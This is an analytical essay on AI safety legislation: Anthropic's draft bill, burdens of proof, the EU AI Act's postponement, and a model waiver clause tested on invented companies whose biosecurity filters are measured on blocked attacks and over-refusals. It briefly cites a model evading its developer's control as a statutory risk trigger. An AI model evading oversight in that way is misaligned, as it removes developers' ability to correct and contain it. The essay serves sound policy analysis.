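Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. It could be hard to prove that the virus in the invented case is an imminent risk, because someone who got instructions from the model might need months to make it, and the government might not know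 that anyone was trying.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, describes the court procedure. The Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any outside evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model on sale. This is a serious flaw, because the court needs to weigh the harm of wrongly blocking a model against the harm of wrongly leaving it on sale, and the draft requires it to consider only the first.

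Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI criticizes another part of the draft, which lets evaluators certify themselves. He expects them to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. FRONTIER's July text is meant to prevent this by requiring evaluators to hold a license. They would generally lose it if models they had verified proved inadequately protected, unless they had identified the problem and the developer had ignored their advice.

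There is still a reasonable argument for going to court first, since an official who can stop a product without persuading anyone else can also use that power to punish a company. Hashim is very critical of the draft, but thinks it reflects Anthropic's experience as a target of a capricious administration. He also praises its provisions on company security and automated AI research. Anthropic calls the draft's policies sensible and has said it will rewrite the wording on state laws.

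People who want stronger powers do not trust the companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders in September that the government, not AI companies, should set binding safety standards. They argued that voluntary transparency lets companies decide how much to disclose. Representative Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor of SAFE, put the burden on developers more explicitly. She said developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use, in a release from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

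An approval rule works only if the agency can review models on time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on another proposed framework, in which a federal evaluator had to test each model before release. If the evaluator missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so an understaffed agency would have made the requirement meaningless. Without a deadline, the same agency would keep safe models off the market. What happens when the government is late can therefore matter as much as the formal burden of proof.

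Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more in November than the company's October draft offered. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* supports mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a government power to block risky training. He also wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. One practical advantage of a waiting period is that developers can't claim it is technically impossible, only that it costs too much or that rivals won't wait.

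David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to serve itself. The usual worry is that small rivals won't be able to afford to comply. This is less of a problem if the heaviest duties fall only on the biggest companies. FRONTIER's July text defined its top tier as developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. But a big company can still benefit from a standard that matches safeguards it already has, as some refiners did from strict lead limits. That is a reason to check Anthropic's claims against other evidence, but it doesn't show that its proposals are bad.

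### What the executive branch does now

Shortly before the June draft that led to FRONTIER, President Trump signed an executive order that, according to Roll Call, set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. The arrangement seems to have become less voluntary since then. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's approval requirement would in effect formalize the administration's current approach, and that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

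If developers meet that deadline, it will be harder to argue that Illinois's 2028 requirement is impossible to meet. Meeting it won't show that the auditors are competent, though, since a company can hire an auditor quickly even if there is no agreed method for the audit.

If an approval process rests on executive policy, the next administration could easily change or drop it, and a developer that cannot provide a required safeguard would have no statutory right to a waiver. A statute could set the standard of proof, the deadline for a decision and the grounds for an exemption in advance.

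### How the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. It came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the first deadline. The amendment did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

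The heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Philips, had already called for a two-year pause in July 2025, complaining of unclear and overlapping rules. A spokesman for the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, replied that there would be no pause, but the Commission proposed one four months later.

The Commission argued that Europe was not ready for the law. European standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards that companies could follow, and many countries had not yet appointed authorities to enforce it. Both facts were easy to check, so this claim is better supported than most.

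However, the missing standards made compliance more expensive and less certain without making it impossible. The standards are voluntary. A company that follows them is presumed to comply, but it can also demonstrate compliance in another way. The Act also lets the Commission adopt its own specifications if the standards are late. But a company that needed an outside body to certify its system could not comply if no such body existed.

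The Commission had to justify the delay because it was proposing the law, and it published a staff working document instead of a full impact assessment. No company had to show that it had tried to comply. A company that had prepared for August 2026 got the same sixteen-month extension as one that had done nothing, and had probably wasted some money by preparing early. This is defensible when the main obstacle is the government's own lateness, but then the government should have to explain why it was late and what will be different next time.

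The Commission originally wanted the duties to start once it had confirmed that standards and other support were available, with the new dates only as the latest possible start. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Fixed dates let companies plan, and they stop a slow standards body from determining when the duties start. But the duties also won't start early if the standards are ready sooner.

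The delay may also have permanent effects. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems marketed before its duties begin, unless their makers significantly change the design, so systems released during the sixteen-month delay can also qualify. A delay with an interim standard, such as a duty to register each system and keep test records, would have left a smaller gap.

### Designing a waiver

A waiver helps only the firms that prove they need it. The 1973 car exhaust case left open whether an applicant must prove good-faith effort as well as failure. An AI law should require proof of both. The main evidence would be the staffing and test records in the applicant's file.

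The waiver should be short, partly because a short waiver makes it reasonable to demand less proof. In an earlier example, wrongly requiring a measure cost $200 million and wrongly excusing the developer cost $2 billion, so the developer had to prove infeasibility with 91 percent confidence. If the $2 billion loss were spread evenly over five years, a six-month waiver would risk only $200 million. The two losses would then be equal, so the right standard would be a preponderance of the evidence. A good interim safeguard would reduce the risk from the waiver further, but the developer should still bear the burden of proof.

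Repeated renewals can turn a short waiver into a long one, as happened with the one-year delay for car exhaust standards. Each renewal should require new evidence and stricter proof, and renewals should have a final limit. If no developer can comply by then, the requirement is probably wrong, and the regulator should change it for everyone instead of granting more exceptions.

It is harder to avoid penalizing the firms that complied. Since 1977, the U.S. Clean Air Act has let some makers of heavy engines sell engines that exceed an emissions limit if they pay a charge, which EPA must set high enough to remove any competitive disadvantage to manufacturers that meet the limit. The truck maker Navistar tried to meet a limit on nitrogen oxides with a different technology from its rivals and failed. In January 2012, EPA let it keep selling its engines for a charge of up to $1,919 each, without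 first asking for public comment.

Navistar's rivals sued, and in *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012) the D.C. Circuit struck down the rule because EPA had no good reason to skip public comment. Within weeks, Navistar announced that it would adopt its rivals' technology. EPA's final rule that year set the maximum charge at $3,775, nearly twice the maximum in the rule the court struck down. The case suggests that regulators should publish a proposed waiver before granting it, because rivals know what is possible and have a reason to object if the charge is too low.

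A charge also discourages developers from exaggerating their costs, provided the regulator uses the same figures to decide on the waiver and set the charge. The regulator should later check those figures against actual spending.

### A model clause

A legislature could combine these features with the split burden in a clause like this:

1. The regulator may require a safety measure if it identifies a specific way that a model could cause serious harm, gives evidence of that danger, and shows that the measure has worked on at least one system.
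2. The requirement starts on its stated date. A developer that cannot comply may apply for a waiver at least 90 days before, and must file all its relevant tests, costs, staffing records and internal assessments.
3. The regulator publishes the application, without trade secrets or dangerous details, and gives anyone 30 days to respond.
4. The developer must prove, on a preponderance of the evidence, that it cannot comply by the date, that it made a serious effort, and that no other available measure would give equal protection. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the developer loses.
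5. A developer cannot comply if no known method will work in time, or if the cost is far out of proportion to the harm avoided. Losing customers to rivals is not a ground for a waiver if the requirement also binds those rivals.
6. The regulator may rely on its own forecast that the developer can comply only if it publishes the method and margin of error and lets the developer answer.
7. A waiver lasts up to six months. Renewal requires new evidence and clear and convincing proof, and no developer may have a waiver for more than 18 months in total.
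8. During the waiver, the developer must use the best protection that its tests show to be practical. It must also pay the regulator whatever it saves by not complying in full.
9. If the regulator has not decided by the start date, the developer must follow the terms in paragraph 8 until it does.
10. A year after the waiver ends, the developer reports its actual costs and results, and the regulator publishes them beside the forecasts.
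11. The regulator may still stop a model if it proves that the model is too dangerous to sell even with the interim protection.

Paragraph 9 is a compromise. If the decision is late, the developer can sell the model, but only with protections in place. Paragraph 11 covers very dangerous models that nobody can make safe enough. The regulator bears the burden of proof there because the dispute is again about danger, not feasibility.

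### Two claims under the clause

Suppose the regulator requires every developer, from July 1, to block 99 percent of expert attempts to get virus instructions while refusing no more than 2 percent of ordinary biology questions. A hypothetical company, Alder, applies for a waiver in March. Twelve engineers have spent six months on four designs, and the best one blocks 96 percent of attempts and refuses 8 percent of biology questions. Checking biologists' identities would lower refusals to 3 percent. Alder also tried a published filter that had blocked 99 percent of attempts on a small model, but it blocked only 94 percent on Alder's.

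Two rivals report similar failures. A supplier says its filter will reach 99 percent by autumn, but has tested it only on small models. From this evidence, the official puts the chance that Alder can comply by July 1 at 30 percent. Alder has therefore shown that its claim that it cannot comply by then is 70 percent likely to be true, and it gets the waiver. Until January it must use the 96 percent filter and the identity checks. If full compliance would cost $41 million over those six months and the interim protection costs $25 million, Alder pays the difference of $16 million.

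Alder would have lost if the law had required clear and convincing evidence and the official had taken that to mean 75 percent. It will face that standard if it wants a renewal, and by then the supplier's filter should be ready to test.

A year later, Alder and one of its rivals meet the requirement. Another invented company, Birch, is about to release its first frontier model and says that a 99 percent filter is "not technically possible". Two of its engineers spent three weeks testing a general-purpose filter, which blocked 85 percent of attempts and refused 11 percent of biology questions. Birch never tried a specialized filter. Its file includes a memo in which an engineer recommended one and a manager rejected it to save money. Birch also says that customers will leave if its model refuses too many questions.

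Birch's claim of infeasibility fails on every point. Two companies have already done what Birch calls impossible, Birch made little effort, and the rivals it fears must follow the same rule. The regulator doesn't need to prove that Birch's engineers could build the filter by the deadline.

The case would be harder if Birch had applied at the same time as Alder. Its claim might then have been true, since nobody could meet the requirement, but it still would not have qualified for the waiver under the clause because of its lack of effort. That is harsh, and it could be a mistake to treat a small company this way. The legislature could let small developers rely on Alder's published results if they adopted the same interim protection and paid the same kind of charge.

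If Birch were richer and less honest, it would be harder to catch. It could assign twenty engineers to five designs it expected to fail, then file a long, accurate record of the failures. The regulator would then depend on rivals and suppliers to notice what was missing from the record, or on its own experts to try the method Birch had avoided.
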